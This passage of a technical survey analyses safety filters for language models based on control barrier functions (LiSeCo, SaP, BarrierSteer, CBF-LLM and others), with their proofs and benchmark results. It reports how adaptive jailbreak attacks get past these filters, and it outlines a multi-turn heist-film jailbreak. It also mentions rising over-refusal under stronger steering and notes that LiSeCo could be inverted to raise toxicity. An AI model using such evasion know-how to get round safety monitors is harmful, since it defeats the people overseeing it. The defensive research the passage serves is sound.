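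The margin makes it possible to calculate how much interference the filter can tolerate. Suppose something disturbs the first token's velocity by at most $\delta$, and $L$ is the largest effect that a unit of input can have on $\dot h_1$. There are two ways to deal with the disturbance:

- A designer who knows $\delta$ can demand an extra $L\delta$ in the inequality, which preserves the original floor.
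- Without this change, $h$ still stays above a lower floor, itself above $\varepsilon$, as long as the pass starts above that floor and $\delta$ is within a *disturbance budget*.

With the simulation's settings, the budget is about $0.117/L$. It covers only errors in how the filter moves the first token. If the equations for the other tokens are wrong, the error directly affects $\dot h$, which the filter cannot immediately influence. Singh and colleagues offer only a sketch for this case.

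Errors in the classifier are simpler to account for. The filter needs a twice-differentiable score, so an operator may have to replace the real classifier with a smooth approximation. If the two scores never differ by more than 0.03, a margin of 0.1 on the approximation guarantees a margin of at least 0.07 on the original.

### A simulation with two tokens

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a transformer with two tokens and one attention head. Each token is a point on a circle, and the toxicity score depends only on the angle between the last token and a fixed safe direction. The threshold corresponds to 60 degrees, the margin to 53 and the target clearance to 37. They ran 150 trials without disturbances, then 40 for each size of disturbance, choosing the disturbances to do harm.

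| | Filter based on Silvestre and colleagues | Filter with a margin |
|---|---|---|
| Median closest approach to the threshold | 0.080 | 0.340 |
| Mean closest approach | 0.138 | 0.298 |
| Trials that crossed the threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Trials that breached the margin of 0.1 | not applicable | 1.3% |
| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.10 | 55% | 18% |
| Breached the margin, disturbance up to 0.10 | not applicable | 42% |
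| Crossed the threshold, disturbance up to 0.20 | 78% | 65% |
| Average size of the input (root mean square) | 0.43 | 24.2 |

The new filter stayed much further from the threshold, but its inputs were about 56 times as large. The comparison also favours it somewhat, because the earlier filter wasn't required to keep a margin. Lowering that filter's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 would have given it a margin of 0.1 as well, but the simulation doesn't include this variant.

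According to the theorem, no trial should have breached the margin, but two of the 150 (1.3%) did. The theorem assumes that the filter updates its input continuously, whereas the program updated it at intervals. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause, since the inequality changes very quickly near the margin, but they did not test it by shortening the intervals. Another possible cause is that the input $u$ lost its influence. On a circle, for each position of the last token, there are at least two positions of the first token where the coefficient of $u$ is zero, and the required input grows without limit near them. This might also explain some of the very large inputs.

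The classifier's gradient causes a similar problem. It is zero at the safest point on the circle, so the filter has no influence there either. Singh and colleagues exclude a neighbourhood of every such point, and their guarantee lasts only until the state leaves the remaining region. They state that their results cover the mathematical model and the score, not a deployed language model.

### From a smooth flow to real layers

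A real transformer has a few dozen layers, so a theorem about a flow applies to it only if the layers follow that flow closely. Sander and Ablin (2022) showed in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* that adding layers does not eliminate the difference between the network and the flow unless neighbouring layers compute similar functions.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the hidden states in trained language models, mainly the Pythia family. The first and last layers turned them by close to 90 degrees. In the 410-million-parameter model, each middle layer turned most hidden states by roughly 26 degrees. Successive changes pointed in largely unrelated directions, which a smooth flow would not produce. Liu and colleagues conclude that most layers probably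 work like an ensemble, making similar corrections whose errors average out, though they cannot rule out other explanations.

*Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks* (2026), however, treats each layer of a trained model as one coarse step along a flow and replaces it with a more accurate step. The loss fell with further training, which suggests that a model can learn to work as a flow but doesn't show that existing models already do.

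Step size matters for safety because a state can jump across the safety boundary from one layer to the next. On the simulation's circle, a turn of 26 degrees in the wrong direction would take the last token from the target clearance at 37 degrees to 63 degrees, past the threshold. A discrete-time barrier would avoid this problem, but it would require a new proof of the first token's influence, because the input generally no longer enters the inequality linearly.

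The ellipsoid is also an idealisation. Karagodin, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Normalization in Attention Dynamics*, explain that it matches the original transformer, which rescales hidden states after each update. Models such as GPT and Llama instead rescale only the copy that each layer reads, so the hidden state can grow. Its direction still moves on a sphere, but changes more slowly as the hidden state grows.

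This affects the first token more than any other. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that in GPT-2 models the first token's hidden state is typically close to ten times as large as the others, and that one attention head in layer 3 raises its size from about 500 to 3,600. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) gives a formula in which the effect of a small edit on the rescaled vector is inversely proportional to the hidden state's size. The same edit would therefore turn the first token's vector about a seventh as far after that layer as before it.

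On the other hand, language models attend heavily to the first token, and its influence on the last token is proportional to that attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that this keeps a model from mixing its tokens together too much, because a head with no useful information to gather can attend to a token that carries almost no meaning. A filter that steers the first token would give it content, which all those heads would then pick up. This could make the filter effective, but it could also spoil the text, and finding out would require an experiment on a trained model.

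### A new pass for every token

The proofs cover a single pass through the layers, but the model makes a new pass for each token, and the classifier scores a longer text each time. Neither theorem ensures that $h$ and $h_1$ are high enough at the start of a new pass. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes, and any pass that starts with either value too low has no guarantee.

The proofs also don't cover the random sampling of the next token. The classifier scores the text followed by the token that the last hidden state predicts, but the program may sample a different one. A hidden state whose most likely next token is harmless can still give a toxic token a probability of 1%.

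Within a single forward pass, the filter is stricter than necessary. Only the final layer's output determines the next token's probabilities, so a score that crosses the threshold at layer 10 and recovers by layer 32 does no harm, but the filter would still intervene. The classifier would also have to give sensible scores to half-processed hidden states at every layer.

Starting again at each token also adds a lot of computation. If the filter moves the first token differently in each pass, the hidden states of all later tokens change too, and their stored keys and values no longer match the equations. The software would have to process the whole text again for every new token instead of reading the cache. At the thousandth token, it would run 1,000 tokens through the layers instead of one.

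## What is guaranteed when hidden states are pushed back across a learned boundary?

The filters of Silvestre and colleagues and of Singh and colleagues steer the first token and rely on attention to carry the effect to the last token. Editing the hidden state that the classifier reads is more direct and makes the control problem much easier, and researchers have tried it on trained language models. LiSeCo, SaP and BarrierSteer all learn a boundary between safe and unsafe hidden states from labelled text, and push a hidden state back when it is on the unsafe side.

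### LiSeCo: one flat boundary per layer

In *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024) train a linear classifier for each layer that LiSeCo controls. The classifier computes a score $w\cdot x$, which is a weighted sum of the components of the hidden state $x$. An increasing function turns this score into a probability that the text is toxic, so an upper limit on the probability sets an upper limit $c$ on the score. For example, a probability limit of 0.5% gives a $c$ of about −5.3.

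If the score is above $c$, the controller adds the shortest vector $\theta$ that brings it down to $c$. To find this vector, split $\theta$ into a part along $w$ and a part at right angles to $w$. The part at right angles makes $\theta$ longer without changing the score, so the shortest vector has no such part and equals $kw$ for some number $k$. The new score has to equal $c$:

$$w\cdot(x + kw) = w\cdot x + k\|w\|^2 = c$$

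Solving for $k$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{c - w\cdot x}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$, $x = (1, 2)$ and the limit is 6. The score is $3 + 8 = 11$, which is 5 too high. Since $\|w\|^2 = 25$, $k = -5/25 = -0.2$ and the controller adds $(-0.6, -0.8)$. The new hidden state is $(0.4, 1.2)$, and its score is $1.2 + 4.8 = 6$. The controller leaves any state with a score of 6 or less unchanged. The same formula can enforce a minimum score instead, so anyone who can use LiSeCo to make text less toxic can also use it to make text more toxic.

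The formula does not account for how a push affects later layers. Ideally, the controller would minimise the total size of the pushes over all layers, accounting for how a push at layer 10 changes the input to layer 11. Cheng and colleagues gave up this goal because no formula solves the problem and a numerical search would slow down the generation of every token. Each push is the smallest for its own layer, but the total may be larger than necessary.

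The guarantee about the score still holds under this simplification. Cheng and colleagues confirmed it on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, as expected, because the algebra does not depend on the model.

### From the score to the text

Whether the text also improves depends on the model. The proof that controlling the score also controls the text requires the classifier to agree with the rest of the model at every hidden state. But the classifier learned from hidden states produced by ordinary text, and the controller creates ones that ordinary text may never produce. High accuracy on held-out text is no evidence that the classifier agrees with the model at those states.

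A linear classifier makes the condition even stricter. Its score doesn't change when the hidden state moves at right angles to $w$, so no such movement, however large, can be allowed to change the toxicity of the output. In Llama 3 8B, 4,095 of the 4,096 independent directions would have to be irrelevant to toxicity. The condition also treats the output as a fixed function of the hidden state, although the program draws each token at random.

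In practice, controlling the score only partly controls the text. Cheng and colleagues tested LiSeCo on sets of prompts, half of which had led the uncontrolled model to write something toxic or negative. In all three models, stricter limits produced fewer toxic or negative continuations, so an operator can adjust their frequency by changing the limit. But even the strictest limit did not eliminate them, and the range of adjustment was narrower for toxicity than for sentiment. LiSeCo reduced negativity about as well as AcT, an earlier steering method, and better than prompting the model to be positive. Cheng and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that some properties can be read linearly from hidden states but not controlled linearly.

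The experiments on switching from English to Spanish show more clearly that the score can be within its limit without the text changing as intended. The formula put the score within its limit at every layer the controller acted on. The average probability that the output was Spanish was 0.40 when the controller acted only on the last layer of Llama 3, and 0.99 when it acted on all layers from layer 8 onwards.

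Gemma often wrote several more English words before it switched, even though the controller had corrected the scores from the first token. On text unlike the training data, it frequently ended up writing in French or Portuguese. The classifier was trained only to distinguish English from Spanish, so it may well have classified these languages as Spanish.

### SaP: a boundary with many sides

A single flat boundary may be too crude for a category as broad as harmful text. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) instead presents SaP (Safety Polytope), a method that learns a polytope, a region with flat sides, such as a cube. Each side is a linear inequality, and a state is safe only if it satisfies all of them. A small network first converts the hidden state at layer 20 into 16,384 features, which helps the sides to specialise. One side came to respond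 mainly to kidnapping and another to bullying, although the training program was not given these categories.

During training, a safe example must satisfy every inequality, and an unsafe one must violate at least one. At runtime, SaP searches for the nearest hidden state that satisfies them all. No simple formula gives this state, so the program takes 100 small steps to reduce a weighted sum of the violations and the distance from the original state. Because the sum also includes the distance, the result may still violate some inequalities. SaP therefore lacks even LiSeCo's guarantee about the score, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it has no rigorous theory yet.

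They tested SaP against nine attack methods:

| | Llama 2 7B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attack success rate, without → with SaP | 12.9% → 0.3% | 55.8% → 3.3% | 27.6% → 11.8% |
| Success rate of the adaptive attack alone | 60% → 2% | 100% → 14% | 100% → 100% |
| Score on the knowledge test MMLU | 45.8% → 45.7% | 63.4% → 63.3% | 52.7% → 52.7% |

The adaptive attack adjusts its attempts to the target model. For Qwen2, it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 11.8%, since the other eight attacks succeeded 0.8% of the time on average.

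Chen and colleagues also tried having the program simply write "Sorry" as soon as the polytope classified a state as unsafe. On Qwen2, 90% of the adaptive attacks still succeeded. This suggests that the polytope classified most of these attacks as safe. If so, better steering could not have stopped them.

A classifier can be good at recognising unsafe text and still be a poor guide to which edits will prevent it. On Ministral, an ordinary neural network of similar size recognised unsafe text slightly more accurately than the polytope (92.9% against 90.8%). But when Chen and colleagues steered with the network in the same way, attacks still succeeded about 41% of the time on average, compared with about 3% for SaP.

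Even the low rate for SaP on Ministral calls for some caution, because the steered model wrote incoherent text under many attacks. Some attacks may have failed only because the answer was too garbled to be harmful.

### BarrierSteer: a curved boundary

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) allow the boundary to curve and use control barrier functions to steer. They train several neural networks (four by default), $b_1$ to $b_K$, each of which should be non-negative at safe hidden states. To get training data, they attacked each model with prompts for 320 harmful behaviours and had a classifier label the responses. They then applied each response's label to the layer-20 hidden state of every token in it, which produced about 2.75 million examples per model. These labels are coarse, because if an answer only becomes harmful in its last paragraph, its harmless opening is labelled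 unsafe too.

The training program minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{safe } x}\;\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\,-b_k(x)\big) \;+\; \lambda\sum_{\text{unsafe } x}\max\big(0,\;\min_k b_k(x) + \varepsilon\big)$$

The first sum penalises every barrier that is negative at a safe state. The second penalises, with weight $\lambda$, every unsafe state where all barriers are above $-\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and two barriers have the values 0.3 and −0.2. The penalty is 0.2 if the state is safe and zero if it is unsafe. If the values are instead 0.3 and 0.05, the penalty is zero for a safe state and $0.15\lambda$ for an unsafe one.

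This procedure trains a classifier. Neither sum involves how hidden states change or how a filter could affect that change, and a constraint function must account for both to be a barrier.

At runtime, the filter compares the hidden state $x_t$ of the newest token with that of the token before. If every barrier is non-negative, it does nothing. Otherwise it solves a small quadratic program to find the permitted change closest to the actual change $u_0 = x_t - x_{t-1}$:

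$$\min_u \|u - u_0\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla b_k(x_t)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\,b_k(x_t) \;\text{ for every } k$$

It then replaces $x_t$ with $x_{t-1} + u$. The number $\alpha$ sets the steering strength and has the same role as the constant $c$ in the barrier inequality.

### Combining several barriers

To avoid solving a program with many inequalities, Tran and colleagues merge the barriers into one:

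$$B(x) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\sum_{k} e^{-\kappa\,b_k(x)}$$

$B$ is a smooth approximation of the lowest barrier and never exceeds it, so if $B$ is non-negative, all the barriers are. With barriers at 0.2 and 0.5 and $\kappa = 10$, $B$ is 0.195. Since only one inequality remains, the usual formula for the smallest correction applies. Computing the correction took 2.4 milliseconds per steered token on Qwen2 1.5B, compared with 191 milliseconds for SaP. In a test of complete responses, the filter raised the total time from 35 to 39 seconds, while SaP raised it to 102.

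A small $\kappa$ makes $B$ much lower than the barriers it combines. With $\kappa = 1$, the same two barriers give $B = -0.35$, even though both are positive. This affects how to interpret the main test of combining barriers. Tran and colleagues trained 14 barriers for Qwen2, each on one kind of harm, such as fraud or hate speech. Without a filter, 22.8% of responses were harmful, compared with 4.7% on average with a single barrier and 0.9% with all 14 merged.

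For this test, Tran and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 0.01, which puts $B$ more than 260 below the average of the 14 barriers. The inequality then probably requires much larger pushes than the separate barriers would. With $\kappa$ at 10 or above, the merged barrier left between 7.6% and 8.5% of responses harmful, which is worse than the average single barrier. The paper reports only the rate of harmful responses for this test, so we can't tell how much the strong pushes damaged the text. Combining barriers does seem to help by itself, however, because solving the program with 14 separate inequalities left only 1.8% of responses harmful.

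The curved boundaries also helped. When Tran and colleagues replaced the neural networks with linear classifiers and merged them in the same way, the share of harmful responses rose from 0.9% to 2.9%.

### The assumption that makes the theorem easy

Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier inequality for $B$. A hidden state that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, and if it starts outside, the violation shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\alpha}$ per update. The proof needs a rule for how the hidden state changes, and they choose

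$$\dot x = u$$

In the general form $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)\,u$, this sets $f$ to zero and $g$ to the identity matrix, so the filter alone determines the hidden state's velocity.

Under this rule, almost any smooth function is a barrier. The definition asks whether some allowed input satisfies

$$\nabla b(x)\cdot u \ge -\alpha\,b(x)$$

At a safe state, $b$ is non-negative, so the right-hand side is zero or negative and $u = 0$ satisfies the inequality. At an unsafe state, a large enough push along the gradient satisfies it, unless the gradient is zero. The requirement that some $u$ satisfy the inequality therefore holds almost automatically, though it usually fails when inputs are limited. It would also hold for a neural network trained on randomly shuffled labels, provided the network was smooth and its gradient was not zero at the boundary or on the unsafe side.

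For the car approaching a stationary lorry, this assumption would mean that the filter could directly set the speed at which the gap changes, so that $\dot d = u$. The gap itself would then be a barrier, and a car one metre from the lorry at 20 metres per second would count as safe because the filter could stop it instantly. A real filter can only apply the brakes, which could not stop the car in that distance.

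The rule is exact at the moment of an edit but does not account for what the model does afterwards. The next token's hidden state does not start from the edited one, and it may already be far outside the safe set when the filter first reads it. The filter also acts only once a barrier is negative, whereas the filter in the car starts braking while there is still some margin. The language model's filter therefore enforces a correction after each violation, which is weaker than forward invariance.

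Silvestre and colleagues had the opposite difficulty of proving that their filter could influence the score at all. This was harder, but we would also have learned more about the transformer from a complete proof.

In the abstract of *BarrierSteer*, Tran and colleagues make their theorem's guarantees conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. They also state that the guarantees apply to hidden states and that the method offers no worst-case guarantee for text. They give two reasons: a finite dataset cannot cover every hidden state, and the later layers and the choice of tokens can still turn a state the barriers rate as safe into harmful text.

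### How far does one update move the state?

Even if $\dot x = u$ were exactly right, a state outside the safe set could take a long time to return. Take a single barrier $b(x) = x$ on a line, with $\alpha = 0.01$. The state is at −0.5 and nothing else moves it. The inequality requires $u \ge 0.005$, so the filter moves the state to −0.495. Each update removes 1% of the violation that is left, and after $n$ updates the barrier is at

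$$-0.5 \times 0.99^n$$

Halving the violation takes about 69 updates. The filter makes at most one update per token, so the model would write several sentences in the meantime.

The result is different if the state has just moved, because the inequality restricts the change since the previous token:

| Barrier at the previous token | Barrier now, before correction | Barrier after correction |
|---|---|---|
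| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.205 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.495 |
| −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

When the state has just crossed the boundary, the filter cancels the whole movement, which makes the state safe again immediately. This may be why such a small $\alpha$ can work. When the state is unsafe but already improving, the filter does not change it.

A larger $\alpha$ speeds up the return to the safe set. With $\alpha = 1$ and no other movement, the filter calculates an update that would remove the whole violation if the barrier were linear. On a curved barrier, some of the violation can remain. Suppose $b(x) = 1 - x^2$ and the state is at $x = 2$. The barrier's value is −3 and its slope is −4, so the filter moves the state by −0.75 to 1.25, where the barrier's value is still −0.56. Tran and colleagues confirm that one update is not guaranteed to bring the state into the safe set.

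### Tests on four models

The filter may still work well even though the theorem is weak. Tran and colleagues tested theirs on 80 harmful behaviours held out of the training data. They used nine static attack methods, all of which had supplied training examples, and an adaptive attack that had not, which works against the model while the filter is running. They also measured over-refusal (the share of harmless requests that the model refuses) and scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

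| Without → with BarrierSteer | Gemma 2 9B | Ministral 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static attack success | 19.5% → 0.0% | 51.2% → 0.8% | 6.1% → 1.3% | 23.9% → 0.7% |
| Adaptive attack success | 70% → 53% | 74% → 19.6% | 72% → 1.6% | 62% → 24.8% |
| Over-refusal | 28.0% → 32.0% | 20.4% → 21.0% | 41.6% → 43.4% | 27.6% → 29.4% |
| MMLU | 71.9% → 71.9% | 64.7% → 63.1% | 46.5% → 46.6% | 55.7% → 55.7% |
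| GSM8K | 74.2% → 73.7% | 64.2% → 62.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The filter stopped nearly all the static attacks. SaP did less well in the same test, where 23.9% of attacks on Ministral succeeded, compared with 3.3% in SaP's own study. Tran and colleagues point out that some earlier tests included harmful behaviours that were also in the training data, which makes a defence look better than it is.

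The correction itself contributed much of the effect. On Gemma, Tran and colleagues used the same barriers only to decide when to intervene, and then applied a fixed edit. Adding a fixed vector left 18.2% of static attacks successful, and removing the component along a fixed direction left 12.5%. With the barrier's own correction, no attack succeeded. They did not tune the strength of the added vector, so tuning it might have narrowed the gap.

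The adaptive attack still succeeded despite the filter in about half of cases on Gemma and in a fifth to a quarter on Ministral and Qwen2. The Gemma result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The filter stopped almost every attempt only on Llama 2, where a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly did about as well, limiting the attack's success rate to 2%. However, the reminder also raised over-refusal to 68% and more than halved the GSM8K score.

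Tran and colleagues also say that they used a steering strength of $\alpha = 0.01$ for these results, but their more detailed results list the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama 2 under $\alpha = 0.1$. At 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 18.7% of the time on Llama 2, 61.3% on Ministral and 73% on Gemma, which for Gemma is no better than having no filter.

### The price of stronger steering

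An operator could respond to adaptive attacks by increasing $\alpha$. On Qwen2, raising it to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate to 2.7% but badly degraded the model. The MMLU score fell from 55.7% to 37.8%, and over-refusal reached 77%. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, since each question has four possible answers.

On Ministral, raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.2 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 19.6% to 11.3%, but it also raised over-refusal from 21% to 68% and lowered the GSM8K score from 62.6% to 10.3%. An operator would have to tune $\alpha$ for each model, and a small error could make the model much less useful.

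On Gemma, stronger steering did not improve safety against the adaptive attack. No static attack succeeded at any setting from 0.01 upwards, but the adaptive attack succeeded between 53% and 73% of the time throughout that range, including 67% at $\alpha = 1$. The most likely explanation is that the adaptive attack finds harmful responses whose hidden states the barriers classify as safe. The filter does not act on those states, so making it stronger does not block these responses.

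Qwen2's GSM8K score fell from 24.9% to 13.0% at the default setting, and was still 13.0% when steering was weakened to $\alpha = 0.001$. SaP and two methods with fixed edits caused almost the same drop, but ReFT-r1, which edits the same layer, reduced the score only to 22.9%. The cause may therefore be something several of these methods share, such as how the software applies their edits, rather than the barrier correction in particular.

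## Is the guarantee firmer when the filter acts on text instead of hidden states?

BarrierSteer's theorem relies on a rule for how hidden states change, and that rule leaves out everything the model does after an edit. A filter that acts on text needs no such rule, because the next text is exactly the current text plus the chosen token. Text is also what the user reads. *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) puts a filter of this kind, CBF-LLM, between the language model and the random draw of each token.

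### Text as an exactly known state

In CBF-LLM, the state $x_k$ is the whole text after $k$ new tokens, and the dynamics append the next token $t_k$:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k \oplus t_k$$

This equation is exact for every language model, so the filter needs no safety margin for prediction errors. The model's weights affect only the probability $P(t)$ of each token.

The random draw also stops being a problem. The vocabulary is finite, so a program can form every possible next text and score it before drawing. If it removes every token that leads to an unacceptable text, the draw cannot pick one. Like the simplex proof, this argument requires no assumptions about the untrusted component, so it would hold even for a model trained to write harmful text.

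Miyaoka and Inoue score texts with a constraint function $h$ and keep a token only if

$$h(x \oplus t) \ge \gamma\,h(x)$$

This is the discrete-time barrier inequality. The filter sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Suppose the current text scores 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 0.6, so the next text must score at least 0.3:

| Token | Probability | Score of the next text | Probability after filtering |
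|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.625 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.375 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |

Token C would leave the score positive, but the score would fall too far in one step.

Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest possible change in relative entropy, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution $Q$ differs from another:

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_t Q(t)\ln\frac{Q(t)}{P(t)}$$

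A short way to see it is to let $Z$ be the total probability of the tokens that pass, which is 0.8 in the example, and $P_A$ the rescaled distribution $P/Z$ over those tokens. For any $Q$ that uses only passing tokens,

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = D(Q\,\|\,P_A) + \ln\frac{1}{Z}$$

The last term is the same for every such $Q$. The term before it is never negative and is zero only if $Q = P_A$, so $P_A$ is the closest permitted distribution. Miyaoka and Inoue's program departs from this slightly. To save time, it tests tokens from most to least likely and stops when 30 have passed, so it also drops less likely tokens that are acceptable.

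A filter that makes the smallest change at each step can still change the whole text more than necessary. Suppose a model starts half its texts with sentence A and half with sentence B, and that 10% of its endings after A are acceptable, while all of its endings after B are. Among the acceptable texts, 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, start with A. If a filter accepts both openings and then removes bad endings, half the texts still start with A, so A's few acceptable endings appear far more often than they would without the filter.

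### What the induction proves

If the initial text has a non-negative score and at least one token passes the filter at every step, the usual discrete-time proof applies and the score never becomes negative, whichever tokens are sampled and however long the text gets. The proofs about the first token covered only a single pass through the layers, and the stochastic barrier bound weakened with every token. As a statement about a score, the text filter's guarantee is therefore considerably firmer.

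As with the hidden-state filters, the proof does not show that the classifier's score is right. The guarantee covers only the toxicity score that the classifier assigns, although Rodríguez Abella and colleagues describe the filter as ensuring that the text itself stays within limits such as a toxicity threshold.

The score also has to make sense for unfinished sentences, because the filter applies it after every token. Miyaoka and Inoue used a classifier trained on complete texts, and they acknowledge that it may classify "It is a nice day" correctly but misclassify "It is a".

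The proof also does not show that a token will always pass the filter. The algorithm searches until it finds 30 acceptable tokens, and it does not specify what to do when fewer exist for a given text.

### The experiment with positive text

Miyaoka and Inoue tested the filter on Llama 3 8B, aiming to keep its text positive. A sentiment classifier gave each text a probability of being positive, neutral or negative, and $h$ was the positive probability minus the larger of the other two. They chose 50 five-token openings from Reddit. Each opening had a positive $h$, as the proof requires, but had led the unfiltered model to write text with a negative $h$. The model then continued each opening for up to 30 tokens, and GPT-5-mini, a separate OpenAI model, graded the results from 0 to 1.

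| $\gamma$ | Rejected tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| 0 | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| 0.2 | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| 0.6 | 335 | 0.347 | 0.350 | 0.135 |
| 0.8 | 575 | 0.327 | 0.385 | 0.140 |
| 1 | about 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

At $\gamma = 1$, the filter never lets the score fall. The score also cannot exceed 1, so each improvement leaves fewer acceptable tokens for the next step. The filter rejected about 350 candidates for every token it accepted, and one text that began "I agree with you on" ended in a string of hashtags, including "#lovely #fun #easter #eaa". GPT-5-mini gave these texts by far the highest grade for positiveness and the lowest for naturalness.

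Values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.8 performed about equally well. Miyaoka and Inoue recommend a value between 0 and 1 and compare $\gamma = 1$ to a blocklist, but in their formula the plain blocklist is $\gamma = 0$, which removes only tokens that make the score negative. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the barrier inequality to a simple threshold.

The grades also show how much the classifier's score can differ from the positiveness of the text. The filter kept the score non-negative at every setting, but GPT-5-mini rated average positiveness at only 0.35 to 0.39 for all settings below 1. One text that passed was a complaint about having seen too many 3D games.

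A second version of the filter looks further ahead by sampling blocks of three tokens until $K$ of them satisfy the inequality, then picking one of those according to the model's probabilities. Miyaoka and Inoue compared it with an existing method, blockwise best-of-$K$, which samples $K$ blocks and takes the one with the highest score. With $K = 2$, all of the filter's texts were positive, compared with 70% for best-of-$K$. With $K = 4$, the figures were 100% and 98%, and with $K = 5$ both methods produced only positive texts.

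Miyaoka and Inoue name GPT-5-mini as the judge of naturalness in this comparison, but they don't name a separate judge of whether a text was positive. If they used the filter's own classifier, 0% was certain in advance, because the filter discards every block that the classifier rejects, while best-of-$K$ has to use one of its $K$ blocks even if all of them are bad. The filter's texts did score higher for naturalness at $K = 2$ (0.72 against 0.59), which is independent evidence in its favour.

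### Scoring a text before it is finished

Miyaoka and Inoue introduced the blocks to let through sentences such as "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which start badly and end well. A three-token block is too short for that sentence because the block ends before the compliment.

Another solution is to score a partial text by how it is likely to end. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) defines $V(x)$ as the probability that the finished text will be safe if the model continues from $x$ without a filter. Its filter keeps each token $t$ for which $V(x \oplus t)$ is at least a threshold $c$, and rescales the probabilities of the kept tokens, as CBF-LLM does. "You are clumsy" can pass if the model usually goes on to say something kind.

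This score has a useful property that a sentiment score lacks. The probability of a safe ending now is the average of the probabilities after each possible next token:

$$V(x) = \sum_t P(t)\,V(x \oplus t)$$

$V(x)$ is an average of the values $V$ would take after each possible next token, and an average cannot be larger than all of its terms. So if $V(x)$ is at least $c$, at least one token keeps $V$ at or above $c$, and the filter always has a token it can allow. This makes $V - c$ a true barrier and not just a constraint function. It is constructed like the barrier based on an evasive manoeuvre, with the model's own continuation as the manoeuvre.

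Einbinder and colleagues prove that at every point the filtered model's chance of finishing safely is at least $c$. After the last token, the text is either safe or unsafe, so $V$ is 1 or 0. The definition therefore implies a stronger guarantee: if $V$ is exact and $c$ is above zero, a text whose $V$ starts at or above $c$ would always finish safely, according to whatever test defines "safe".

They also limit how often the filter interferes without need. If the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely with probability $p$, the filter changes at most this share of the answers that would have been safe anyway:

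$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.95$, the limit is about 5% for $c = 0.5$ and 21% for $c = 0.8$. For a mixture of prompts, the second factor becomes its average over the prompts that produced the safe answers.

However, nobody can compute $V$ exactly, because that would mean adding up all possible continuations, so Einbinder and colleagues train a classifier to estimate it. The estimates need not average out correctly, so the filter can run out of tokens or let an unsafe text finish. Choosing $c$ using held-out safe answers can restore a limit on needless interference. This protects the model's usefulness but does not limit the rate of harmful answers.

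*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) waits for the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, before a guardrail model scores the text. If the guardrail rejects the claim, the program deletes it and samples a new one. This avoids judging half-sentences, but the theory assumes that a text with an unacceptable beginning is always unacceptable as a whole. An essay that states a racist claim to refute it would violate this assumption.

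Kang and colleagues' program retries only the latest claim after a rejection, which can change the relative probabilities of acceptable texts. In the example with openings A and B, half of the texts start with A instead of 9%. This contradicts their theorem that the procedure, without its optional resampling tricks, keeps the original model's relative probabilities for all acceptable texts. The theorem would hold if the program restarted the whole text after each rejection. A separate result gives a statistical upper bound on risk, but risk is measured by the guardrail's own score, so the bound does not account for the guardrail's mistakes.

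Some harm builds up over a text. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) extends the state with a tracker that records how much of a fixed budget is left. If each insult uses 1 unit of a budget of 3, a fourth insult breaks the constraint. The paper proves that generation can meet such a constraint with probability one. As with $h$, the guarantee covers only what the cost function counts.

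### A barrier for whole conversations

An attacker can also spread a harmful request over several messages that each look harmless. In one example, the user first asks about heist films, then about how the characters plan and escape, and finally for a complete plan. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), current safety classifiers roughly approximate safe sets and cannot ensure forward invariance across turns.

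Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, try to provide this invariance. One step is a dialogue turn. A sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, converts the user's message at turn $k$ into a vector $u_k$. A small neural network then updates a state of 768 numbers:

$$x_k = f(x_{k-1}, u_k)$$

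A second network uses $x_k$ and $u_k$ to predict the embedding of the chatbot's reply. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions resemble the embeddings of the real replies.

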